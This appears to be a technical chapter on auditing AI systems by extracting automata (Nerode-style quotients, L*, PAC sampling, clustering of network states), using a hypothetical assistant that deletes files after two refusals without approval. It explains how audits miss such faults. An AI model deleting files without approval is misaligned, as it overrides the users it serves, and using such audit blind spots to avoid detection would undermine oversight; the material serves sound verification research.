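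Being in the same cell is transitive, so this relation is too. Two equivalent histories also remain equivalent when the same input is added to both, for the same reason as in Nerode equivalence, so the equivalence classes can serve as the states of an automaton.

The auditor can choose the cells to suit the question. They can divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and put two distributions in the same cell if, for each symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. They can also group distributions by how they rank the symbols, or only by which symbol is most likely. All the assistant's unlocked histories have p between 0.9 and 1, and all its locked ones have p below 0.1, so setting κ = 10 reduces its 22 classes to two and gives the graph of the original two-state machine.

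Carrasco and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Myhill-Nerode theorem for these quotients. It uses *probabilistic deterministic finite automata* (PDFAs), in which each state has a distribution over the next symbol, and the symbol that occurs determines the next state. For any choice of cells, the number of classes is finite if and only if there is a PDFA whose next-symbol distribution is in the same cell as the system's after every history. The smallest such PDFA has one state per class.

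A system can have many classes even when its outputs fall into few cells. The assistant that accumulates approvals without limit always deletes with probability 0 or 1, so its outputs need only two cells, but it has infinitely many classes. Mayr and colleagues give an example of an automaton in which the distributions of five states occupy only two cells at κ = 2. None of these states merge, because for every pair, some continuation leads to different cells. The same automaton shrinks to four states if the cells depend on the ranking of the symbols, and to three if they depend only on the most likely symbol.

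The quotient preserves the cell at each step, but not the probability. If p were just under 0.1 after every locked history, ten requests without approval would have about a 65% chance of causing at least one deletion, yet the two-state graph for κ = 10 would be the same. Equal intervals are therefore a poor default for a safety rule. The upper bound of the lowest cell should be a probability of violation low enough that the auditor would accept it even with repeated attempts.

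### How many classes trained networks have

Mayr and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM they had trained on 1,400 human TATA boxes, which are six-letter sequences in the parts of DNA that control genes. With κ = 10, the automaton had 811 states, too many to summarise the network's behaviour well, since there are only 5,461 sequences of at most six letters. Cells based on the full ranking of the symbols gave 299 states, and cells based on only the most likely symbol gave 79. Cells designed for DNA, which record only whether A and T are together at least as likely as C and G, gave the smallest automaton, with 54 states. All four automata passed a final comparison with the network on randomly sampled sequences.

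The results were worse for an LSTM trained on 4,800 logs from a distributed file system, with an alphabet of 30 symbols. Every run reached its 10,000-second limit before the automaton was finished. With κ = 3, the unfinished automaton had 660 states and disagreed with the network on 3% of 1,000 test logs. With κ = 5, it had 3,014 states and disagreed on 80%. Part of this difference comes from the time limit, since finer cells leave more classes to find. Agreement is also easier with κ = 3, because each interval covers a third of the probability range.

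A third experiment used the same approach to compare two transformers that predict the next character of malicious web requests. One had 27,000 parameters and the other 6.5 million, and both were more than 97% accurate. Within a minute, the algorithm found that they disagreed about the most likely first character, before either had received any input. But when Mayr and colleagues tried to build an automaton for each transformer separately, the error was still high after 12,000 seconds. These models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments give little reason to expect a small quotient for a whole language model. The automaton has much less to represent if the abstraction records only approvals, requests and deletions instead of every character.

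### Artefacts at the borders

Carrasco and colleagues show that if two distributions share an interval-type cell, no symbol's probability differs between them by more than 1/κ. An automaton built from these cells is therefore correct within that tolerance. However, distributions that are within the tolerance of each other don't always share a cell. If a border lies at 0.95, the probabilities 0.9499 and 0.9501 fall into different cells, while 0.9501 and 0.9999 fall into the same one.

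One badly placed border can create many classes, because the definition considers every continuation. The assistant whose p drifts from 0.98 down to 0.92 is an example. If the range is cut into intervals of 0.05 instead of 0.1, with each border belonging to the interval above it, the outputs occupy only three cells, since p is below 0.05, between 0.90 and 0.95, or at least 0.95. But when an approval is fresh, p takes ten unrelated messages to fall to 0.95 and drops below it with the eleventh, whereas when the approval is already four messages old, p drops below 0.95 after seven more. Each age from 0 to 10 messages therefore forms its own class. With one class for older approvals and one for locked histories, this makes 13 classes, compared with two for intervals of 0.1.

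Eleven of these classes record only how soon p will cross a border that the auditor chose. The auditor can detect this by moving the borders slightly and rebuilding the automaton. The division between locked and unlocked histories remains with any border between 0.01 and 0.92, but the eleven classes disappear unless a border lies between 0.92 and 0.98.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which studies how much structure a random process has, considers whole futures instead of single outputs. Crutchfield and Young introduced its central construction, the *causal state*, in 1989. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability distribution over everything that may follow.

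For a system that generates its own symbols, as a language model does, this is nearly the same as exact equivalence. The probability that the symbols x, y, z follow the history u is the product of three next-symbol probabilities:

M(u)(x) · M(ux)(y) · M(uxy)(z).

If two histories have the same next-symbol distribution after every continuation, they have the same distribution over futures. Conversely, the distribution over futures determines the next-symbol distribution after every continuation that has positive probability. Causal states therefore differ from exact classes only in excluding zero-probability continuations, and small differences in probability split them as easily as they split exact classes.

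Causal states add a measure of how much each state matters. Suppose users of the assistant with unlimited approvals send requests twice as often as approvals, in random order. In the long run, the assistant has no unused approvals half of the time, one a quarter of the time, two an eighth of the time, and so on. It has ten or more only about 0.1% of the time. The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of this distribution over causal states, which is the average amount of information about the past that an ideal predictor has to keep. Here it is exactly two bits, although the assistant has infinitely many causal states.

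An automaton with ten states would therefore describe the assistant nearly all of the time. This can mislead an audit because the percentages depend on the users, and someone who sends a thousand approvals in a row will take the assistant far outside those ten states. The system's misbehaviour can also occur in a rare state. Researchers have looked for predictive states of a related kind by examining the activations of trained networks instead of comparing outputs.

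### Weighted automata and the rank of the Hankel matrix

Some systems with infinitely many classes still follow a simple rule. A *weighted automaton* with r states keeps a list of r numbers instead of being in one state at a time. Each input symbol has a fixed matrix that multiplies the list, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers.

One can find how many numbers a system needs by arranging its outputs in an infinite table called the *Hankel matrix*, with a row for every history u and a column for every continuation w. Each entry is f(uw), the system's output after u followed by w. Two histories are exactly equivalent if and only if their rows are identical, so the number of classes is the number of different rows. The *rank* of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can obtain all the others as weighted sums. By a classical theorem, the number of states in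 the smallest weighted automaton for f equals the rank.

The rank is never larger than the number of classes, and it can be far smaller. Suppose that an approval now fades without ever levelling off. The assistant stores a number s, which an approval sets to 1 and a deletion sets to 0. An unrelated message or a refused request multiplies s by 0.999, s starts at 0, and the probability of deletion is p = 0.98 · s. With exact arithmetic, each further unrelated message after an approval gives a new value of p, so there are infinitely many classes. But each row of the Hankel matrix is a mixture of just two rows:

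row(u) = s · row(a) + (1 − s) · row(empty history).

The rank is therefore 2. About 693 unrelated messages after an approval, s has fallen to one half, and the assistant's behaviour is the exact average of its freshly unlocked and locked behaviours. The two-number description also has no borders, so it avoids the countdown that cells produced.

The disadvantage is that the auditor no longer has a graph to search. Algorithms can efficiently check whether two weighted automata with rational weights compute the same function. But Paz showed in 1971 that no algorithm can decide, for probabilistic automata in general, whether some input sequence raises the probability of acceptance above a given threshold. Checking a safety rule means answering this kind of question. Researchers have extracted weighted automata from trained networks, so the approach is practical for describing a system, but checking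 a rule on the result may require a further step that turns the numbers back into finitely many states.

### Distances between states

Another option is to measure how much two states differ, not just whether they do. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed a *bisimulation metric* in 2004 that does this for decision problems with rewards. For each action, it adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the distributions of next states. The largest of these totals is the distance between the two states. States at distance 0 behave identically.

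The distance between distributions is usually the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If there are only two outcomes and they are 1 apart, it is the difference in the probability of either outcome, so distributions that give an outcome probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 are 0.03 apart. Such distances make the problem with tolerances precise, because two steps of 0.03 may add up to 0.06 but never to more. They do not solve it, because an auditor who wants finitely many states still has to decide which nearby ones to merge.

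### What a bounded observer can distinguish

All these definitions compare histories under every possible continuation, however long. In the preprint *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) considers only differences that an observer with limited memory and time could detect.

The environment is a finite *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has finitely many hidden states, and an agent chooses actions and receives observations with known probabilities that depend on the hidden state. The observer is a controller with at most m memory states that selects each action and updates its memory after each observation. Interaction ends after T steps. Nixon proves the main results for a version in which the controller may use different rules at different steps. One memory state is then enough to carry out any fixed sequence of actions, and more memory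 states let the controller adapt to what it observes.

For two histories h and h′ of the same length, Nixon defines the distance

d(h, h′) = the largest value, over all such controllers, of the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the remaining observations after h and after h′.

If d(h, h′) = 0, no controller with m memory states can tell the histories apart within the horizon, and the quotient merges them. This relation is also a right congruence. Nixon proves that the quotient gives every controller in the family the same distribution of observations as the original environment. Any other history-based model with this property maps onto the quotient, so none has fewer classes. Two minimal models map onto each other, so the quotient is unique up to renaming its states.

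Uniqueness holds only for distance 0. If one merges histories up to a distance ε > 0, the relation is again a tolerance, and different groupings are possible. Nixon's bound applies to any grouping in which all members of a class are within ε of each other. Suppose that the observer receives a reward at each step, and that the expected rewards after two histories never differ by more than L times the distance between the histories. Then replacing the environment by the quotient changes a controller's expected total reward by at most

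L · T · ε.

The reasoning is short: merging changes the expected reward by at most L · ε at each step, and there are T steps.

Nixon tests the bound on the Tiger problem, a standard example in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger on the left, the agent will hear it there again with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. After hearing it on the right, the probability of hearing it on the left next is 0.255. With T = 2, the two histories are therefore 0.49 apart and can be merged when ε = 0.5. For an artificial reward that depends only on the observations, with L = 1, the bound is 1 · 2 · 0.5 = 1.00, while the actual error is 0.12.

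The usual reward in this problem is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the other. Nixon takes L to be the difference between the best and worst reward, 110, which gives a bound of 110 · 2 · 0.5 = 110. The actual error is 2.89. The bound is as large as the whole range of rewards in one step, and Nixon calls it vacuous.

The assumption behind the bound also seems to fail in this case. For a controller that always opens the left door, the expected reward is −83.5 after hearing the tiger on the left and −6.5 after hearing it on the right. This controller never listens, and Nixon calculates that such controllers get the same distribution of observations after both histories, so its distance is 0. The rewards differ by 77, so no finite L is large enough. This happens because, as Nixon acknowledges, the distance measures what the observer can see, while the reward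 depends on where the tiger is. For scores that depend only on the recorded observations and actions, the exact quotient preserves every controller's expected total.

The Tiger results also show how little exact merging achieves. With T = 10 and one memory state, there are 2,047 histories and 1,024 classes. Only the 1,024 full-length histories merge, because they have no steps left in which to differ. If the controller must use the same rule at every step, the number of classes drops to 56. Such a controller either always listens or always opens the same door, so what it can find out depends only on the number of past observations of each kind, not on their order.

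Nixon states these results for environments that an agent explores. Applying them to an audit is an inference that treats the audited system as the environment and the auditor as the bounded observer. The hidden state would be the assistant's memory, the actions would be the auditor's messages, and the observations would be the assistant's replies and deletions. A system with fixed memory has finitely many hidden states, but Nixon's method needs their transition probabilities, which an auditor would not normally have, and its running time grows exponentially with T.

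The inference would also make the classes depend on the auditor's limits, which other users do not share. The assistant described earlier keeps only the 2,000 messages before the current one. An auditor with 500 messages left cannot distinguish a fresh approval from one that is 1,000 unrelated messages old, so the quotient puts both in the same class. But for a user who sends another 1,000 unrelated messages, only the older approval expires.

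## Learning an automaton by querying the system

An auditor using only queries can prove that two histories are inequivalent, but not that they are equivalent. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* therefore treats histories as equivalent until a run of the system shows a difference in their later outputs. It builds the smallest automaton that fits all the outputs seen so far, looks for an input sequence for which this automaton gives the wrong output, and uses that sequence to find a new class of equivalent histories.

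L* uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* runs the system from its initial state on a chosen input sequence and records the output. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the system on every input sequence and, if not, returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which they disagree. The basic algorithm also assumes that the system is deterministic.

### The observation table

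Suppose the office assistant normally carries out one deletion per approval, but has a fault that makes it carry out a third deletion request after refusing two in a row. Any other message resets its count of refusals. The auditor does not know about the fault and can only send the inputs a (approval), d (request to delete) and n (anything else).

L* stores its results in an *observation table*. Each row is a history u, each column is a suffix w, and the cell where they meet contains F(uw), the last output after u followed by w. The upper part of the table holds histories that may represent different states. The lower part holds every one-input extension of those histories that isn't already in the upper part. At the start, the upper part contains only the empty history, and the columns are the single inputs a, d and n. The assistant never deletes a file in response to a or n, so those two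 columns contain only zeros and the tables below omit them.

In the column for d, the empty history has 0, because the assistant refuses a request at the start. The three lower rows are a, which has 1, and d and n, which have 0. L* checks whether the table is *closed*, meaning that every lower row is identical to some upper row. The table is not closed, because a has 1 and no upper row does. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds the three extensions of a to the lower part.

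| Part | History | Output after d |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 0 |
| Upper | a | 1 |
| Lower | d | 0 |
| Lower | n | 0 |
| Lower | aa | 1 |
| Lower | ad | 0 |
| Lower | an | 1 |

The table is now closed. It must also be *consistent*, meaning that if two upper histories have identical rows, adding the same input to both must produce histories with identical rows. This is the right-congruence property, checked only on the histories in the table. Here the two upper rows differ, so the condition holds trivially.

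L* builds an automaton, called the *hypothesis*, from a closed and consistent table. It follows the quotient construction, but uses the distinct upper rows as states instead of classes. The input x leads from the row of u to the upper row that matches the row of ux. Here the hypothesis has two states, and its six transitions are the same as the correct assistant's. L* has made 21 queries of up to three inputs each, and none has revealed the fault.

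### From two states to four

An equivalence query can now return the counterexample ddd, on which the hypothesis outputs 0 at the last step and the assistant outputs 1. Of the 27 three-input histories, only ddd shows that the hypothesis is wrong, and no shorter history does.

Angluin's version of the algorithm adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part, so d, dd and ddd join the empty history and a. In the column for d, the new rows have 0, 1 and 0. The table is closed but no longer consistent, because the empty history and d both have 0, but adding the input d to each gives d and dd, which have 0 and 1. L* therefore adds a column for dd, which is the added input d followed by the suffix d that showed the difference.

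There is still a conflict between the histories a and dd. Both have 1 in the column for d and 0 in the column for dd. After an unrelated message, however, the assistant carries out a request if the history was a and refuses it if the history was dd. This adds the column nd, and the upper part becomes:

| History | d | dd | nd | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | Locked, no refusals |
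| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Locked, one refusal |
| dd | 1 | 0 | 0 | Locked, two refusals |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unlocked |
| ddd | 0 | 0 | 0 | Locked, no refusals |

There are now four different rows, and every lower row matches one of them, so L* proposes a four-state machine. Each cell in the table below gives the next state and the output.

| State | Input a | Input d | Input n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, no refusals (start) | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, one refusal, 0 | Locked, no refusals, 0 |
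| Locked, one refusal | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, two refusals, 0 | Locked, no refusals, 0 |
| Locked, two refusals | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, no refusals, 1 | Locked, no refusals, 0 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, no refusals, 1 | Unlocked, 0 |

This machine matches the faulty assistant exactly. The suffix nd is needed because two refusals have the same effect as an approval, except that an approval survives an unrelated message. If the assistant kept its count of refusals through unrelated messages, the histories a and dd would be equivalent and three states would be enough.

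### How many queries L* needs

Suppose the system has n classes and k input symbols, and the longest counterexample has m inputs. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, and the hypothesis can never have more than n states, so there are at most n − 1 counterexamples. Each one adds at most m histories to the upper part of the table. Counting the extensions, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1)) rows. It starts with k columns and gains at most n − 1 more, since every new column separates upper rows that were identical.

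For the faulty assistant, with n = 4, k = 3 and m = 3, the limit is 52 rows and 6 columns, or 312 cells. The final table has 16 rows and 5 columns, and 70 different input sequences fill its 80 cells because some cells share a sequence.

Newer algorithms make fewer queries. L#, which Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) describe and extend in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, stores all runs in a tree and chooses queries that separate states it hasn't yet distinguished, so it doesn't have to fill every cell of a table. The number of membership queries grows at most in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of inputs, n is the number of states and m is the length of the longest counterexample. A long counterexample therefore adds far fewer queries than in L*, where m multiplies the number of rows.

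All these bounds count an equivalence query as a single step, however much work it takes.

### Random sampling in place of equivalence queries

With query access alone, an auditor cannot answer an equivalence query exactly. Instead, they can run the system on a number of test histories and accept the hypothesis if all the outputs agree. Angluin gave a rule for how many random histories to use. The auditor chooses a probability distribution D over histories, a tolerated error rate ε and a tolerated failure probability δ. For the i-th equivalence query, they draw

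(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

histories from D, independently of each other, and round the number up. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 histories, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

The rule makes it unlikely that a poor hypothesis will pass. If the i-th hypothesis disagrees with the system on more than a share ε of the histories in D, each draw misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and all the draws for that query miss it with probability at most δ/2^i. The probability that any such hypothesis passes is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, however many queries L* makes.

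Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, any hypothesis the auditor accepts disagrees with the system on at most a share ε of the histories drawn from D. This kind of guarantee is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The automaton's *fidelity* under D is the share of histories on which it agrees with the system, so in this example its fidelity is at least 99% with the same probability. The guarantee doesn't cover any other distribution, and an unapproved deletion counts the same as any other disagreement.

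The choice of D can decide whether the auditor finds the fault. If D consists of histories of ten inputs, with a, d and n equally likely at each step, about 12% of histories make the faulty assistant delete a file that it would not delete under the two-state hypothesis. With 369 draws, the auditor is practically certain to find one. Suppose instead that D is the distribution of real conversations, and only one in 500 contains three consecutive requests without an approval. The auditor then has about a 48% chance of missing the fault with 369 draws. Accepting the two-state machine would not violate the guarantee, because an error rate of 0.2% is below the permitted 1%. Yet if the assistant handles a million conversations, about 2,000 will include an unapproved deletion.

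### Using the network's own state to find counterexamples

An auditor with internal access can search for counterexamples more systematically. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) introduced a way to do this for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and tested it more widely in an extended version (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022). Their networks accept or reject each sequence, so L* learns a DFA. They answer each membership query by running the network.

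For an equivalence query, they divide the network's possible state vectors into blocks and treat each block as one state of a second automaton. To find a block's transitions, they take the first vector that reached it, feed each input symbol to the network from there, and note the block of each resulting vector. They follow the same inputs through the L* hypothesis at the same time and look for two kinds of conflict:

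- The network accepts a sequence that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. The sequence is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
- Two sequences lead to the same block but to different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix separates those two states. Weiss and colleagues add it to both sequences and run the network on the results. If the hypothesis is wrong about either one, they have a counterexample. If it is right about both, the block contains vectors that the network treats differently, so they split the block in two and start the comparison again.

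The splits follow the network's behaviour, so the number of blocks grows slowly even when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network's output confirms it. But the search can end too early, because it stops following a path when it returns to a known block. If a network implements the faulty assistant, and its vector after one refusal falls into the same block as its start vector, the search may never reach the third request. The hypothesis and the second automaton then agree, although both differ from the network.

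To reduce this risk, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting the space along the ten dimensions where the conflicting vectors differ most. They also test extra sequences before accepting a hypothesis. When they removed both precautions, L* usually stopped at its first hypothesis. For networks trained on five-state automata over three symbols, the extracted automata then had about two states and agreed with the network on roughly 65% of sequences.

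### Automata from trained networks

With these precautions, the method worked well on networks that had learned their task. The 2022 paper uses 30 randomly generated automata with five or ten states and three or five input symbols. Weiss and colleagues trained six networks on each automaton, 180 in all, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. For the ten-state automata, extractions from LSTMs with 500 hidden units took 16 seconds on average and returned exactly ten states, with full agreement on sequences of up to 1,000 symbols.

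LSTMs with only 50 units learned the same ten-state automata less well, averaging 91% accuracy on their test sets. The extractions reached the time limit, and the extracted automata had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on about 90% of sequences. The extra states reflect the networks' behaviour rather than a fault in the method, because L* only creates a state when the system's outputs require it. An automaton much larger than the intended one therefore shows that the network has learned something else.

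The advantage over random sampling was greatest where accepted sequences are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with ordinary letters, where a random string almost never contains correctly nested pairs. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every depth, but larger automata can handle deeper nesting. With 400 seconds per extraction, the results were:

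| Network | Search for counterexamples | Greatest nesting depth learned | Agreement with network on its training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Blocks of state vectors | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Blocks of state vectors | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 94.19% |

The extraction from the GRU, a network of gated recurrent units, also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. Random sampling found no such string.

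A second case shows more clearly that a network with a perfect test score can still make basic errors. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within a few seconds, their search found three strings that the network wrongly accepted, including "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample other than one they had supplied at the start. L* did not produce a useful automaton for this network. After 178 seconds it had a 134-state hypothesis that was little better than chance on the training set, and the next refinement ran out of time. An audit could still use the three strings, because each is a reproducible error even if the extraction never finishes.

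### Testing guided by the hypothesis

Mayr and Yovine published another version of L* for neural networks in 2018. It uses random sampling for equivalence queries, so it needs no internal access and applies to any architecture. L* might never finish, because a network may have infinitely many equivalence classes, so they also proposed a bounded variant. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, compares this variant to stopping after a fixed number of rounds or states. If the bound ends the run, the last hypothesis has not passed its sampling test, so the PAC guarantee does not apply to it.

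Muškardin and colleagues at Graz University of Technology also treat the network as a black box, but they use the current hypothesis to choose the tests. Each test starts with inputs that lead to a known state of the hypothesis, then explores new paths from there. Random sequences may rarely reach that state. They compared this approach with the other two on networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven small languages of zeros and ones. All the networks classified their training and test data correctly, and each extraction had a 500-second limit. The table gives the number of states in the extracted automata for four of the languages.

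| Language | Intended automaton | Blocks of state vectors | Random sampling | Guided by hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| No odd run of ones followed later by an odd run of zeros | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| No three zeros in a row | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of three | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |

Guided testing showed that the behaviour of the network in the second row has at least 3,945 classes, yet two of the three methods accepted a five-state automaton that seemed to show the network had learned the intended language. Muškardin reports one representative run per case, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. A small automaton can result from a weak search for counterexamples as well as from a simple system.

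In another run on the same language, random sampling needed 33,929 tests to refute the five-state automaton and guided testing needed 1,428. After that, guided testing usually found the next counterexample within a few dozen tests, because each larger hypothesis gave it more states to start from.

Muškardin also tested a PAC guarantee on a network trained on balanced parentheses. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, random sampling found two counterexamples and then accepted the hypothesis automaton on the third equivalence query, for which the sampling rule requires 6,685 tests. Guided testing then repeatedly refuted the accepted automaton, using 15 to 354 tests each time. These results do not contradict the guarantee, which covers only the random distribution used for sampling, but Muškardin warns that such a guarantee can create a false sense of security.

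The Graz group won a 2023 competition in which contestants extracted simple models from recurrent networks and transformers without knowing their training tasks. The group's method needed only inputs and outputs, so they could use it for both architectures. Five of the eleven networks that classified sequences behaved like automata with two to nine states. A sixth matched an 18-state automaton on all but 0.0002% of the competition's test data, but stronger testing found many more counterexamples. For another, increasing the automaton from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error only from 0.12% to 0.075%. The group found no useful structure in one network.

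### Active learning compared with learning from data

L* chooses its own queries, unlike methods that learn from a fixed set of examples. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. The paper uses automata from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection for software that builds controllers from specifications. It tries to recover each automaton's behaviour with L*, using random walks for equivalence queries, with RPNI, a standard algorithm that learns an automaton from given traces, and with state-space models trained by gradient descent.

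L* reproduced 77.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, RPNI 56.0% and the state-space models 33.3%. The state-space models also needed orders of magnitude more data. However, Fishell and colleagues excluded L* trials that ran out of time, which favours L*. They also required a state-space model to predict every output of a 20-step trace correctly, but required the learned automata only to generate traces that the original automaton allows.

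A more serious limitation for an audit is that L* queried a simulated automaton with no noise. Such a system has finitely many classes and always gives the same output after the same inputs. Fishell and colleagues acknowledge that this setup does not reflect real applications. Their experiment shows that choosing queries can be very efficient when a small automaton exists, but it does not show that L* would succeed on a trained state-space model.

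### Saving queries with prior knowledge

Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of queries for systems in which errors are permanent. In many network protocols, for example, an invalid message closes the connection, and every later message returns an error. For such systems, L# can end a query at the first error because the rest of the output is already known.

Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of queries further with a *reference*, an automaton that describes in advance which inputs lead to errors. With a complete and correct reference, their version of L# learned a 115-state model of a component in a chip-making machine using 8,368 input symbols on average, including tests. Ordinary L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of a million symbols. They consider a complete and correct reference unrealistic for these machines. A more conservative reference, which they wrote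 by hand from the public specification of a security protocol, also reduced the number of queries in every case they tried.

A wrong reference can make the learned model wrong. When Kruger and colleagues changed four transitions in their correct references, the version that assumes only that the listed errors are real learned an incorrect model in 55.6% of runs. The version that also assumes the list is complete did so in every run. An auditor should therefore be careful about using a developer's claims to save queries. If a developer says that the assistant ends the session at the first unapproved request, and the auditor uses this claim as a reference, the algorithm will never send such a request, and the auditor will have assumed the claim instead of checking it.

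### What changes with a deployed language model

Kruger and colleagues tested protocols, machine components and software monitors, and the other experiments used small trained networks. A deployed language-model agent violates several assumptions that hold for those systems.

Every membership query has to begin in the same state. For a recurrent network, the auditor can do this by setting the hidden state to a fixed vector. For an agent, the auditor has to reset its whole state, including anything it stores outside the conversation. If an approval survives the reset and the next query is d, the assistant deletes a file. L* then records a 1 for the empty history, where the correct value is 0. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's whole environment is safer than opening a new conversation. The auditor can also send d after many different resets and check that the output is always the same.

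L* also has no way to handle answers that vary. Suppose each recorded output has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 70 sequences for the faulty assistant give the right output is then only about 24%. Running each sequence five times and taking the majority output raises this to about 99.5%, but takes 350 runs. A majority vote can also hide a safety problem. If the assistant carries out 2% of unapproved requests, the vote will nearly always record a refusal, and the finished automaton will show an assistant that never deletes without approval.

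Muškardin adapts L* to systems with random outputs, using statistical tests to decide whether two histories have the same output probabilities. This keeps rare outputs in the model but requires far more data. Learning a 35-state simulated grid world took 44,954 runs, and learning a small model of a slot machine took 622,285.

The alphabet causes a different difficulty, because the auditor has to turn each symbol into a real message. The symbol d might become "Please delete the old budget file" or "Get rid of that spreadsheet", and the assistant may respond differently to each. If the auditor always uses the same wording, the automaton describes the assistant's behaviour for that wording only. If they choose a wording at random each time, even a deterministic assistant can appear to give varying answers. Using the model's own tokens as the alphabet would avoid the choice but is impractical,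 because with 50,000 tokens the observation table has 2.5 billion cells before it contains a second state. Muškardin avoids the problem by studying networks trained on small formal languages, and notes that the method cannot yet handle the kind of data recurrent networks are usually trained on.

Each query to an agent takes time and money. For a system with 100 classes and ten input symbols, the main term in the bound for L#, kn², is 100,000 queries. If each query takes ten seconds, running them one after another takes about 12 days, or 58 days if each is run five times. Running them in parallel saves time but not money. The tests that replace equivalence queries add to this total, and Kruger and colleagues report that such tests usually account for most of the interactions with a system.

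## Building an automaton from the network's internal states

An auditor with internal access can record a recurrent network's state vector after each input, as well as its output. If histories of the same class produce similar vectors, grouping the vectors should reveal the classes without a separate experiment for each pair of histories. Marzouk calls this idea the clustering hypothesis. It describes how trained networks tend to behave and is not a theorem. In a deterministic network, identical state vectors guarantee the same outputs for the same later inputs, but similar vectors do not.

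### From vectors to a transition table

Most methods of this kind follow a procedure from the 1990s, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out and test:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record its state vector after every input.
2. Sort the vectors into groups and treat each group as a state.
3. For each group and input symbol, count how often the network moved to each of the other groups or stayed where it was.
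4. If the counts show several destinations, keep the most frequent one.
5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no continuation distinguishes.

For a Mealy machine, the auditor can count outputs in the same way and keep the most frequent one.

Suppose that a network with two hidden units implements the faulty assistant from the previous section, which carries out a third deletion request after refusing two in a row. It might hold these vectors:

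| Class of history | State vector | Output on d |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, no refusals | (−0.9, 0.1) | 0 |
| Locked, one refusal | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0 |
| Locked, two refusals | (−0.9, 0.3) | 1 |
| Unlocked | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 |

The locked vectors are at most 0.2 apart, and the unlocked vector is at least 1.8 from all of them. An auditor who asks for two groups will therefore get one locked group and one unlocked group. If the recorded inputs are random, with a, d and n equally likely, the assistant refuses about 12 of every 13 requests in the locked group and carries out the other one, so the majority rule sets the output to 0. Every request also leaves the assistant in the locked group, so the destinations do not conflict.

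The result is the two-state table of the correct assistant. A recording of 10,000 inputs would contain about 128 deletions caused by the fault, and step 4 would discard them all. An auditor should therefore examine the minority counts before discarding them. Asking for four groups would solve the problem here, but only because the example has four exact vectors and the auditor knows there are four.

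### Quantisation and clustering

The simplest way to form groups is *quantisation*, which divides the range of each hidden unit into intervals. Wang and colleagues trace the version with equal intervals to work by Giles and colleagues in 1992, and Omlin and Giles published further work on extraction in 1996. With two intervals per unit, a network with 128 units has 2^128 possible cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Most stay empty, but the network can still visit a large number of them. Two intervals per unit would also be too coarse for the example, because a border at 0 puts all three locked vectors in the same cell.

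Wang and colleagues use *k-means clustering* instead. It places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The number of groups no longer depends on the number of units, but the auditor has to choose K. If K is too small, vectors that belong to different states share a group, and a deterministic network appears to move from one state to several others on the same input. If K is larger than necessary, minimisation can remove the redundant states.

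In 1994, Kolen raised a more basic objection. A recurrent network can be so sensitive to its state that two nearby vectors move exponentially further apart with each input. Any division of the state space will then produce apparent randomness. To test the practical effect, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the seven Tomita grammars, with random initial state vectors, and extracted an automaton from each network for every K from 3 to 15. The share of the 130 extractions per grammar that produced a fully accurate automaton ranged from 50% to 100% and averaged 75%. Many of the failures were due to small values of K. Once K was large enough, the initial vector made little difference, so Kolen's problem did not prevent extraction from these networks.

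Some of the extracted automata had more states than the grammar needs because Wang and colleagues had trained the networks only on strings of at least three symbols. The extra states reproduced this minimum length, which was a property of the training data and not part of the intended rule.

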